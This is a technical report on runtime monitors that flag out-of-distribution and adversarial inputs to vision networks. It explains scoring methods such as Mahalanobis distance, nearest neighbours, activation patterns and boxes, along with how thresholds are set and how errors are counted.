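# Runtime monitors on the early layers of vision models: detecting out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs

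## What a runtime monitor is and how its errors are counted

A runtime monitor checks each input to a deployed model while the model runs and raises an alarm when the input looks abnormal. This report covers monitors for vision models, which are neural networks that take a camera image and return a label, a set of boxes around objects, or a position. Cars, experimental aircraft landing systems and factory inspection lines use these networks. They return an answer for any image, even one unlike anything in their training data. With a monitor, the surrounding system can withhold that answer before anything acts on it.

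Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trace runtime monitoring to the engineering of dependable systems, where a safety monitor compares a machine's state with safety rules written by experts. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for the pixels of a street scene, so monitors for vision models use statistics from the training data to define what counts as normal. Many of them take their measurements inside the network, which raises the question of whether the early layers, which respond mostly to edges, colours and textures, already carry enough information to catch the inputs that matter.

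### From a camera frame to an alarm

When a car's camera captures a stop sign, the network receives the frame as an array of numbers, three per pixel, and passes it through a chain of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) writes a network of L layers as a composition of functions, so that the output for an image x is f^L(…f^2(f^1(x))…). Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights set in training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, very often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that frame. The network computes its activations anyway, so a monitor needs extra memory and computation only to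 store and compare them.

Units near the input respond to small local patterns. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* sorts most first-layer units of this Google image classifier into Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular angle, and detectors of contrast between colours. Olah et al. (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, follow the progression over five layers from edges through textures to more complex patterns. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, the fifth layer has units for curves, spirals, eyes and, crudely, very small heads, so there is no clear boundary between early and late layers. *Scalable Visual Attribute Extraction through Hidden Layers of a Residual ConvNet* (2021), citing earlier work, reports that deeper units specialise in features tied to particular classes.

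*Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) constrained filters in the early layers to the Gabor form and found that test accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary networks, sometimes above it. All these studies concern older convolutional networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) has since extended the inspection of internal features to a network for landing aircraft.

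An activation monitor reads the activations of one or more layers. The simplest version, which Cheng and colleagues use as a teaching example, checks a single unit in a chosen layer. The engineer computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the unit's activation over the training images. At runtime, the monitor computes z = (a − μ)/σ for each new activation a. For example, if the unit averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and low sun in the lens raises its activation to 4.1 on the stop-sign frame, then z is 4.2. If the activations followed a bell curve, about 99.7 per cent of normal values would lie within three standard deviations of the mean, so 3 is a reasonable alarm threshold, and this frame exceeds it.

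Real activations rarely follow a bell curve (after a ReLU, many are exactly zero), and practical monitors combine many units. Most still use the same design, with a score that is higher for stranger inputs and a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm.

### Four targets

What counts as abnormal depends on the job, and people often run together four candidates that come apart in practice.

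Covariate shift is a change in how images look, such as blur, rain or a new camera, while the classes stay the same. A model may well still label a blurred stop sign correctly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. As they increased the brightness in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, then 55.2, then 37.9. Even at the strongest setting, the network correctly classified one of their example images, a cat. A monitor that flagged every image at the mildest step would have rejected about four correct answers for each wrong one.

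Semantic shift is the appearance of objects or classes that were absent from training. For example, a dog may cross the road in front of a car whose model was trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with no label for dogs. Even if the image is sharp and well lit, the model has no correct label to give. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), which gives this example, calls it "novelty" and reserves "semantic shift" for known objects in unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck. Dario and colleagues call both semantic shift, as does this report. An input that differs from the training data in appearance or content is out-of-distribution (OOD).

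An adversarial input has been deliberately altered to make the model err. The same survey mentions black lines painted on a road so that a model takes them for lane markings. Changes to a digital image can be too faint for a person to notice. A security team would presumably want an alarm even if the attack fails and the model still labels the input correctly.

The remaining category is the model's own errors, on inputs of any kind. A model can mislabel a frame that looks like thousands of its training frames. Guérin and colleagues give the example of an unaltered picture of a frog, and their network also mislabelled 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right, D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) is the true answer, and call everything else out-of-model-scope. The scope is specific to one trained network, so retraining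 changes it even if the data stay the same.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector to see how far OOD detection differs from error detection. They tested it with two networks on 27 sets of abnormal images (new classes, covariate shifts and attacks). The detector used the known labels to flag every abnormal image and no normal one. It used no activations, so its results don't depend on the choice of layer. On the new-class sets, it still missed more than 7 per cent of the model's errors in the median experiment. It missed a larger share on covariate shifts and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers. These shares depend on how many abnormal images the test contains; when nearly every frame is normal, errors on normal frames make up more of the total.

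Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the model errors they catch. This is persuasive for a system that only needs correct answers. It fits less well where an abnormal input matters even when the model's answer is correct, as with tampering. More recently, Dario and colleagues have treated OOD monitoring and out-of-model-scope monitoring as separate tasks.

Whether an alarm counts as correct depends on whether the monitor is meant to detect OOD inputs or prevent errors. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm on a foggy sign that the model has classified correctly. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) counts that alarm as a success at OOD detection but a false alarm at preventing errors. The two counts always agree only for inputs from new classes, because the model cannot classify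 those correctly.

### Counting the errors

As an invented example, suppose engineers try one monitor at two thresholds on a test set of 1,000 normal and 200 abnormal frames, whichever target defines "abnormal".

| | Normal frames (1,000) | Abnormal frames (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold: alarm | 50 | 160 |
| Higher threshold: no alarm | 950 | 40 |
| Lower threshold: alarm | 300 | 190 |
| Lower threshold: no alarm | 700 | 10 |

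The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal inputs that the monitor wrongly flags. At the higher threshold, it flags 50 of 1,000, so the FPR is 5 per cent. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of abnormal inputs that it flags, here 160 of 200, or 80 per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 160 of 210, or about 76 per cent. Precision falls as abnormal frames become rarer, even if the FPR and recall stay the same.

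At the lower threshold, recall rises to 95 per cent and the FPR to 30 per cent, while precision falls to about 39 per cent. Papers often report the FPR at 95 per cent recall, which is 30 per cent for this monitor. Others report the recall at 5 per cent FPR, which is 80 per cent. The two measures are easy to confuse in a results table, although a good monitor has a low FPR and a high recall.

AUROC evaluates a monitor's scores without choosing a threshold. Every abnormal frame is paired with every normal one, 200,000 pairs in this case, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the abnormal frame has the higher score. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing scores, but a high value only suggests that a good threshold exists. As Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, it does not ensure that the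 threshold is easy to find.

### Setting the threshold

Engineers usually have to choose the threshold before they have seen the abnormal inputs, so the common procedure uses only clean data. They set aside normal frames that were not used to fit the network or the monitor, score each one, sort the scores, and pick the value that only the tolerated share exceeds. With 1,000 such frames and a target FPR of 5 per cent, that is the 950th score in ascending order. With a target of 0.1 per cent, only one of those frames would score above the threshold, so strict targets need far more clean data. The procedure sets only the false-alarm rate and does not measure recall.

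The frames must be new to the network because it has adapted to its training images. Scores on those images can be more uniform than scores on new ones, which makes a threshold based on them too strict. The 2021 benchmark set the threshold for ODIN, a monitor that reads the network's output, from the confidences on training images of German traffic signs. In a later test with Belgian signs as the abnormal class, ODIN flagged every Belgian sign and 99 per cent of the normal German ones. Its 100 per cent recall was useless because it flagged nearly everything, though the experiment does not isolate the threshold as the cause.

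Dang and colleagues tested whether tuning a monitor's threshold on examples of threats helps it detect model errors. They tuned 24 monitors, which read either the last layer before classification or the outputs, and tested each against nine threats. Thresholds worked best when the tuning data included the threat used in the test, but this is of little use against unforeseen threats. Adding a mix of other threats did not help. Clean data alone did better on g-mean, the square root of recall times (1 − FPR), and equally well on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The clean data included some images that the classifier got wrong, so the thresholds could still be tuned on errors.

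The monitor's errors also depend on which metric engineers optimise when they set the threshold. In the initial trials, tuning for F1 on these imbalanced datasets set the threshold so low in 116 of 864 runs that the monitor rejected every test image. The usual rule of accepting 95 per cent of correct predictions gave fewer false alarms but lower recall than tuning for g-mean.

A poor threshold can be hard to spot after deployment. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that true labels are often unavailable at runtime. Staff can check the alarms a monitor raises, but nothing alerts them to the frames it wrongly lets pass.

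### Input, activations or output

According to the 2026 landing paper, guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes three places to monitor: the input, the output, and the "situation representation", meaning the model's internal picture of the scene.

An input monitor checks each image before the model processes it. One common design trains a second network to compress and rebuild normal images, and raises an alarm when the rebuilt image differs too much from the original. According to the 2024 survey, simpler signal-processing checks are good at detecting sensor defects and lighting changes, but not new classes. The survey also reports that keeping the monitor independent of the model simplifies the engineering but leaves the monitor with no information about where the model is weak.

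An output monitor needs the least computation, since it can reject any answer below some confidence. But a classifier can be highly confident about an input that belongs to none of its known classes. Its last step, the softmax, turns the final scores x_i into e^(x_i)/Σ_j e^(x_j), which forces the confidences over the known classes to add up to one and leaves no option for "none of these". Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It assigned around 4,000 of them to some digit with a confidence between 95 and 100 per cent.

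Output monitors can catch some of these inputs. In the same study, dividing the final scores by 3 before the softmax and rejecting anything below a confidence of 0.6 filtered out much of the clothing. Object detectors are harder to monitor this way. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for detectors that work on laser scans, notes that detectors still make wrong predictions with high confidence, and that a missed object may produce no detection, leaving no confidence to check. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* describes a related case, in which an image looks valid at the pixel level and yields a confident output while the internal features that the output normally relies on stay inactive. Only a monitor on the activations could detect this directly.

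Early results for such monitors were poor. The benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on 79 datasets, using LeNet, a small and old network. With Belgian signs as the new classes, the input monitor had a recall of 51 per cent at an FPR of 50 per cent, about what random guessing would give. The activation monitor, which read a hidden layer, reached 90 per cent recall at 61 per cent FPR. The output monitor was ODIN, with its 99 per cent false alarms. Across all the datasets, the three monitors did not differ significantly. Monitoring also took about 96 per cent of the processing time.

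More recent designs need less time and memory. The monitor in *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026), which uses probes inside the network, needs 15 milliseconds per image and 5.2 megabytes of memory for its parameters; a camera at ten frames a second allows 100 milliseconds per frame. There is no agreed guideline for choosing which layer to monitor, according to the survey by Ferreira and colleagues. They report that initial layers keep the detail of the raw image, later layers hold its interpretation, and different layers have performed best on different datasets.

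## Measuring distance from the training data at each layer

An engineer who doesn't know which layer to monitor can score many layers and learn from data how much weight to give each score. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) built such a detector for image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, and later papers still use its score as a baseline. The detector measures how far an image's activations lie from those of the training images at the end of each block of layers, from early to late. It works on a trained network without retraining it.

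### Distance scaled by normal variation

Suppose a layer has two units that vary independently. On normal images their activations average (0, 0), with variances of 4 and 1. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both 4 units from the mean in ordinary distance. But the units have standard deviations of 2 and 1, so the first point is two standard deviations from the mean and the second is four. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for this, is √(4²/4 + 0²/1) = 2 for the first point and √(0²/4 + 4²/1) = 4 for the second, so an alarm threshold of 3 would flag only the second.

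For any number of units, the formula is

d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

where f(x) is the list of activations for image x, μ is their mean on normal images, and S is the covariance matrix. S holds each unit's variance and, for each pair of units, a number for how strongly the two rise and fall together.

Those pairwise numbers let the Mahalanobis distance detect unusual combinations of activations that checking each unit's z-score separately would miss. Suppose two units both have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are each two standard deviations from the mean on both units, so they look equally unusual when the z-scores are checked separately. Their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 6.3, because normal images almost never push these two units that far in opposite directions.

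### From activations to one score per layer

Lee and colleagues first shrink each layer's output by average pooling. A convolutional layer applies each of its filters at every position in the image, so a layer with 64 filters and a 32-by-32 grid of positions produces 65,536 activations. Average pooling replaces each filter's 1,024 activations with their mean, leaving 64 numbers.

Next, at each monitored layer, the engineer averages the pooled activations of the labelled training images in each class c to get a class mean μ_c. The engineer then subtracts μ_c from the pooled activations of every image in class c and computes a single covariance matrix S from the differences across all classes. This treats every class as having the same spread around its own mean.

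At runtime, the detector computes the distance from the new image to every class mean and keeps the smallest. Lee and colleagues write the score of layer ℓ as

M_ℓ(x) = max_c [−(f_ℓ(x) − μ_{ℓ,c})ᵀ S_ℓ⁻¹ (f_ℓ(x) − μ_{ℓ,c})]

which is the smallest squared distance with a minus sign, so higher values mean a more normal image. The nearest class doesn't have to be the one the network predicts. An image can lie close to the "dog" mean in one layer and the "truck" mean in another without raising an alarm.

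Lee and colleagues justify the shared covariance by a link to softmax classifiers. If each class's activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) and all classes have the same covariance, the best classifier has exactly the form of a softmax layer. They infer that the features feeding a trained softmax layer might be Gaussian too. The inference is weak, since a softmax layer can also work well on features that are not Gaussian, and it concerns only the last hidden layer. For early layers, the support for the method comes from experiments.

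There is also a practical reason to share the matrix across classes. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), which applies the method to late features, does so because a single class usually has too few examples to estimate its own matrix. CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, has 500 training images per class. The formula uses the inverse of the matrix, but a matrix for 512 features estimated from 500 images has no inverse.

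Before scoring an image, Lee and colleagues compute how the distance changes with each pixel, then shift every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that reduces the distance. In their tests, this added step separated normal from abnormal images better, but it requires extra passes through the network for every monitored layer, which a camera system has to fit between frames.

Much of the Mahalanobis detector's performance came from these additions. In one test, a ResNet (a common convolutional network) was trained on CIFAR-10, and the abnormal images were house numbers from the SVHN dataset. With the threshold set to flag 5 per cent of normal images, the detector caught 54.5 per cent of the abnormal ones using only the score from the last hidden layer. Adding the other layers raised this to 91.5 per cent, shifting the pixels instead raised it to 92.3 per cent, and doing both raised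 it to 96.4 per cent. ODIN, the output monitor, caught 86.6 per cent.

### The weights need abnormal examples

The detector combines the layers' scores in a weighted sum, Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x). The class means and covariances come from normal images alone, but Lee and colleagues use both normal and abnormal examples to fit the weights α_ℓ. They use logistic regression, which adjusts the weights so that the sum separates the two groups as well as possible. A layer that doesn't help gets a weight near zero.

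For the OOD tests, the detector was tuned on 1,000 normal images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset used in the test. For the adversarial tests, a tenth of the test images were set aside, and the regression was trained on normal, noisy and attacked versions of them. The main results therefore come from a detector that was tuned on examples of the kinds of input it had to detect.

Weights fitted to a known attack can cause the monitor to miss an unfamiliar one. Suppose the known attack raises an early layer's strangeness score by 6 and a late layer's by 1, and the regression gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The combined score rises by 5.5. A new attack that raises only the late layer's score, also by 6, raises the combined score by only 0.6, which is too little to trigger the alarm.

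Lee and colleagues tested a partial remedy by tuning everything on images attacked with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the model's error. Anyone with the network and some normal images can make these attacked images. The table shows recall in per cent for their ResNet, using combined scores from all blocks and a threshold that flags 5 per cent of normal images. LSUN is a collection of photographs of scenes.

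| Training set | Abnormal images | Tuned on the same abnormal dataset | Tuned on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9 | 56.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9 | 41.9 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 94.1 |

Lee and colleagues present this as evidence that the detector keeps its performance without OOD examples, which holds for some rows. On CIFAR-100, the detector lost a third to a half of its recall, though it still beat ODIN tuned the same way. They also tuned the size of the pixel shift on FGSM, so the weights may not explain the whole drop.

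The detector also transferred unevenly between attacks. On CIFAR-10, tuning it on FGSM gave an AUROC of 0.94 against the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for a very small change that fools the model. Tuning it on C&W gave 0.96. Against DeepFool, which looks for the shortest route across the boundary between two classes, tuning on FGSM instead of DeepFool lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.78 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.96 to 0.72 for a network trained on SVHN.

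An engineer with only normal images could skip the regression and add the layers' scores directly, but the scores are on different scales. On the data used to fit it, the squared Mahalanobis distance to an image's own class mean averages about the number of features, so a layer with 512 features would dominate one with 64. Rescaling each layer's score by its mean and spread on held-out normal images fixes this, but it gives layers that don't help detection equal weight with those that do.

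### Trouble in the early layers

Without pooling, the covariance matrix of an early layer's large grid of activations becomes unmanageable. For the 65,536 activations above, it would have about 4.3 billion entries, or 17 gigabytes at four bytes each. It also couldn't be inverted, because CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can't vary in 65,536 independent directions.

Pooling doesn't always fix this. *Igeood* (2022), which proposes a rival detector, notes that the covariance matrix in Lee and colleagues' method often has no inverse, so the method has to use a pseudo-inverse. A pseudo-inverse gives zero weight to every direction in which the training activations never varied. This is odd for an anomaly detector, because no normal image has shown movement in those directions.

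Pooling also discards location. On a 32-by-32 grid, a small sticker might cover 16 of the 1,024 positions. If it raises a filter's activation by 10 at each of them, the filter's average rises by only 0.16, which ordinary variation between images could easily hide. Rearranging the activations doesn't change the average, so an edge in an impossible position contributes as much as the same edge in a normal one.

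A monitor can preserve location information by scoring every position separately. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) does this for networks that label each part of an image, such as a street scene. It compares the features at each position with a library of features from the training set and produces a map of distances. The features come from the encoder's output, after the early layers. The same calculation would work on an early layer's feature grid but would require more computation.

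The Gaussian assumption is harder to fix. The zeros that a ReLU produces fit a Gaussian poorly, though averaging over positions smooths them somewhat. Early units also respond to edges and colours that all classes share, so the class means probably lie close together compared with the spread around them. If so, measuring the distance to the nearest class mean adds little to measuring the distance from a single overall mean.

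Direct tests of the assumption use late layers, where it has the most theoretical support, and it fails there too. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the features of the last hidden layer for normality and rejected it for each class.

### The method as a baseline since 2025

Lee and colleagues' results are now dated, and they come from networks trained on images of 32 by 32 pixels. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested the distance on 44 networks trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, but they used only the features just before the final scores. They report that the field has moved to these late features since 2018, so most recent results for "Mahalanobis" provide little evidence about Lee and colleagues' combination of layers.

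Detection performance varied widely between networks, and a more accurate classifier didn't always make a better monitor. One transformer, SwinV2-B, classified 87.1 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, but the distance caught only 41.8 per cent of images from new classes in a test set called NINCO, again with 5 per cent of normal images flagged. For another transformer, with a lower accuracy of 84.5 per cent, the distance caught 68.7 per cent.

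Müller and Hein traced much of the problem to the length of the feature vector, the square root of the sum of its squared activations. In the weaker cases, this length varied far more than it would under a Gaussian with a shared covariance. Images with longer vectors received higher strangeness scores, whatever the images showed. Black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so the detector could accept them as normal. With SwinV2-B, it failed 10 of 17 checks on simple synthetic images, missing at least a tenth of the images in each failed check.

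The fix is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. SwinV2-B then passed all 17 checks, and its recall on NINCO rose to 68.7 per cent. Averaged over the 44 networks and five sets of abnormal images, recall rose from 57.5 to 65.1 per cent. Three networks did slightly worse, and two of those already had well-behaved feature lengths.

It is less clear whether this would help at an early layer. Fog or a dirty lens weakens edges across the whole frame, which may mainly shorten the vectors of edge activations. Dividing each vector by its length would remove some of the evidence of this weakening.

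In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared many scores on convolutional networks and transformers. They found that the best-performing family of scores depended on the network and on how far the abnormal images were from the training data. They then predicted a shortlist of good detectors from eight measurements of how tightly a network's last-layer features cluster by class. This prediction is more useful to an engineer than another average ranking because it needs no abnormal images for the new network, but it covers only last-layer geometry.

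Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) change how the covariance is estimated in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*. They object that Lee and colleagues use one covariance for all classes and compute it from every sample, including corrupted ones. A few extreme samples inflate the estimated spread, which makes later anomalies look closer to normal. Their method first reduces the number of features by random projection, then searches for the subset of samples with the most compact spread and estimates the covariance from those. It also lets the covariance differ between classes. The method takes features from one chosen layer and trains a final classifier on scores from both normal and abnormal examples, so it still needs abnormal data.

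### Comparing with stored examples

A mean and a covariance can misrepresent even simple data. Suppose a unit's activation for stop signs is near 1 by day and near 9 by night. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 4. A frame with an activation of 5 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although no training frame had an activation near 5.

Nearest-neighbour scoring avoids this by keeping the training activations. Sun and colleagues store the last hidden layer's feature vector for every training image, divided by its length. A new image's score is its k-th smallest Euclidean distance to these stored vectors, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. In the day-and-night example, if we skip the division by length, the frame at 5 would be about 4 away from its nearest neighbours and could trigger an alarm.

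On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using nearest neighbours instead of the Mahalanobis distance raised average recall over five abnormal datasets from 62.1 to 70.9 per cent, at 5 per cent false alarms. The Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five, with a recall of 90.8 per cent on the SVHN house numbers against 72.0 for nearest neighbours. It did far worse on the two sets of scenes, catching only 16.5 per cent of images from Places365, while nearest neighbours caught 52.2. Dropping the Gaussian assumption did not improve the score in Müller and Hein's later comparison on 44 ImageNet networks, where nearest neighbours averaged 51.1 per cent, behind the plain Mahalanobis distance and well behind the version with normalised lengths.

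Searching for nearest neighbours requires storing image features. For 50,000 images with 512 numbers each, these take about 100 megabytes at four bytes per number, while the shared covariance matrix for the same layer takes about 1 megabyte. Sun and colleagues point out that approximate search can find neighbours in milliseconds even among billions of images, but a monitor on several layers needs a separate store and search for each layer.

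*FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2022) describes several such multi-layer monitors in the same way, as a detector on each chosen layer and a combiner that turns the detectors' outputs into a decision. Lee and colleagues' design fits this description, with Mahalanobis distances as the detectors and logistic regression as the combiner. Deep k-Nearest Neighbour, an earlier method that the paper reviews, finds the closest training images at each layer and checks whether their labels support the network's prediction. An image that lies near cats in the early layers and near trucks in the late ones would get little support for either label.

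To reduce computation, Crecchi and colleagues replace the stored examples with a small, fixed number of reference points and train their positions. They report up to 50 times fewer points on CIFAR-10 and 82 times fewer on a ten-class version of ImageNet, without losing accuracy on normal or attacked images.

### Selecting a few units: MeetSafe

MeetSafe, a 2025 detector of adversarial inputs, reduces the number of features by selecting units instead of pooling them. It randomly samples up to 500 units from a convolutional stage, runs normal and FGSM-attacked images through the network, and keeps the ten units whose z-scores change most. In the main experiments, the sampled units came from a late stage of a ResNet-50, where attacks usually shifted the activations most.

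The detector then computes three numbers for each image. The first is the local density around the image's ten activations, estimated from the eight nearest neighbours over repeated random subsets of the units. The second is the change in the network's prediction after the image has been blurred and reduced to fewer colour levels. The third, computed from pixels alone, is the variance of the image along directions in which normal images hardly vary. MeetSafe then fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters, to model which combinations of these numbers are normal. It uses eight clusters and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile, which by design flags roughly one normal image in ten.

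The tests of MeetSafe covered four image collections and attacks with FGSM, DeepFool and C&W, as well as attacks that alter colours or shadows. The headline detection accuracy of 96 per cent against classic attacks comes from favourable cases with FGSM. Accuracy counts normal and attacked images together, so guessing gives about 50 per cent. On CIFAR-10, with networks trained for robustness, the eight-cluster version reached 75 to 79 per cent against DeepFool and 80 to 82 per cent against C&W, compared with 64 to 65 per cent against C&W for a Mahalanobis baseline. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes, MeetSafe reached only 50 to 55 per cent against C&W, which is close to guessing.

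The developers also gave the C&W attack access to the detector's score, so that it could search for images that fooled both the network and the monitor. MeetSafe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then about 75 per cent. This figure counts an attack as stopped if the network still classifies the image correctly, even if the monitor raises no alarm. Even so, most Mahalanobis detectors have not passed a test this hard. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the methods that attackers who know the monitor routinely bypass.

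An ablation on CIFAR-10 tested how much each of MeetSafe's three numbers contributes by removing them one at a time. Removing the hidden-unit density, which is computed from the activations of ten selected units, lowered accuracy against C&W by 5 percentage points and raised accuracy against FGSM by almost 3. Removing the blurring check lowered accuracy against C&W by 20 points, and removing the pixel variance lowered it by 19. The hidden-unit density helped more against DeepFool, where removing it lowered accuracy by 12 points, but removing either of the other two lowered it slightly more.

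## Monitors that store activation patterns and ranges

A monitor can store a compact summary of the activations from training and raise an alarm when new activations fall outside it, instead of computing a distance. Several such monitors come from researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. The approach appeals to them because an alarm has an exact meaning, namely that no training image produced activations like these. The first such monitors read only layers close to the output, and later ones also read convolutional layers.

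### On-off patterns

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) reduces each unit's activation after a ReLU to one bit, which is 1 if the activation is positive and 0 if it is zero. Three units therefore produce a pattern such as 101. After training, the engineer runs the training images through the network again and stores, for each class, the patterns of the images the network classifies correctly. At runtime, the monitor compares a new image's pattern with those stored for the predicted class.

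A monitor that required an exact match would flag many normal images, because even 40 units can form about a trillion patterns. The engineer therefore sets a tolerance γ, and the monitor accepts any pattern that differs from a stored pattern in at most γ units. Suppose the stored patterns for stop signs are 101 and 111. The pattern 001 differs from 101 only in the first unit, so the monitor flags it at tolerance 0 and accepts it at tolerance 1. At tolerance 1 the monitor accepts six of the eight possible patterns, all except 000 and 010. At tolerance 2 it accepts all eight, so it can no longer flag any input.

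The monitor stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions about single units. To recognize the patterns 101 and 111, the diagram only has to check that the first and third units are on, because the second can be on or off. A lookup checks each monitored unit at most once, however many patterns the diagram holds.

In practice, these diagrams can handle only about 200 units. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the units whose activations most affect the score of the class in question. In the last hidden layer, that effect is usually the weight connecting the unit to the class. An early convolutional layer with 65,536 activations, like the one in the previous section, is far above the 200-unit limit. Cheng and colleagues also chose layers close to the output because units there tend to represent high-level features.

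They tested one network on handwritten digits and another on German traffic signs, and monitored the last hidden layer of each. The digit monitor used all 40 units in its layer. The traffic-sign monitor covered only the stop sign and used a quarter of the 84 units in its layer.

| Test | Tolerance | Images flagged (%) | Alarms that were real misclassifications (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66 | 10.70 |
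| Digits | 1 | 2.01 | 21.89 |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6 | 31.66 |
| Stop sign | 0 | 32.92 | 10.13 |
| Stop sign | 1 | 15.0 | 19.44 |
| Stop sign | 2 | 7.08 | 41.17 |
| Stop sign | 3 | 4.58 | 54.54 |

At tolerance 3, the stop-sign monitor raised alarms on 4.58 per cent of images, and 54.54 per cent of those were real misclassifications. The percentages in all four stop-sign rows fit a test on 240 images, so the sample was probably small. If it was 240 images, 6 of the 11 alarms at tolerance 3 were correct, and raising the tolerance from 0 to 3 would have removed 66 of 71 false alarms and lost only 2 of 8 correct ones. That is a good trade-off, but with only 11 alarms, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 80 per cent.

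The digit results show that a higher tolerance can make the monitor miss more errors. The network misclassified 1.19 per cent of the digits. Multiplying the two percentages in each row shows that the monitor caught about 69 per cent of these errors at tolerance 0, 37 per cent at tolerance 1 and 16 per cent at tolerance 2.

Cheng and colleagues argue that such a monitor should be easier to certify than a statistical one, because an alarm always means that no stored pattern lies within the tolerance. But an alarm doesn't show that the network's answer is wrong. Even in the best stop-sign result, the network was correct in nearly half the cases that raised an alarm.

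### Boxes and intervals

One bit can't distinguish an activation of 0.1 from one of 50. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, store ranges of values instead. For each class, they take the activations of correctly classified images at a chosen layer, group similar ones into clusters, and record each unit's minimum and maximum within each cluster. Each cluster's ranges form a box with one dimension per unit. The monitor raises an alarm if a new image's activations lie outside every box of its predicted class.

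The clusters solve the day-and-night problem from the previous section. A single range would run from the daytime activations near 1 to the night-time ones near 9 and accept an activation of 5, but a monitor with one box for each cluster flags it.

The original box monitor read a fully connected layer, in which every unit receives every number from the previous layer. These layers are usually near the output. A box needs only two numbers per unit. Shapes with slanted sides would fit the data more tightly, but *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) rejected them after a preliminary study, partly because of the computation needed to build, store and query them.

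A normal image can easily fall outside a box by chance. Suppose a cluster contains 500 training images. On any one unit, a new image from the same source has a 2 in 501 chance of having the highest or lowest activation of the 501. If the layer has 84 independent units, the new image has about a 29 per cent chance of falling outside the range on at least one of them. Real units are correlated and often tie at zero, which lowers this figure, but engineers may still have to enlarge the boxes to avoid frequent false alarms.

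*Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2021) replaced the minimum and maximum with an interval around the mean for each class and unit. The interval runs from μ − 2σ to μ + 2σ and should contain about 95 per cent of normal activations. One extreme training image hardly changes it. With 84 independent units, though, only about 1 per cent of normal images would have every activation inside its interval. The monitor therefore counts the units whose activations are inside their intervals and raises an alarm only if the count falls below a threshold.

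To compare the Gaussian monitor with the box monitor, Hashemi and colleagues trained networks on some of a dataset's classes and used the remaining classes as abnormal inputs. Both monitors read all the fully connected hidden layers. At similar false-alarm rates, the Gaussian monitor detected about as many abnormal images as the box monitor or more, and clearly more on CIFAR-10. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that both monitors sometimes detected too few abnormal inputs, or raised too many false alarms, for industrial use.

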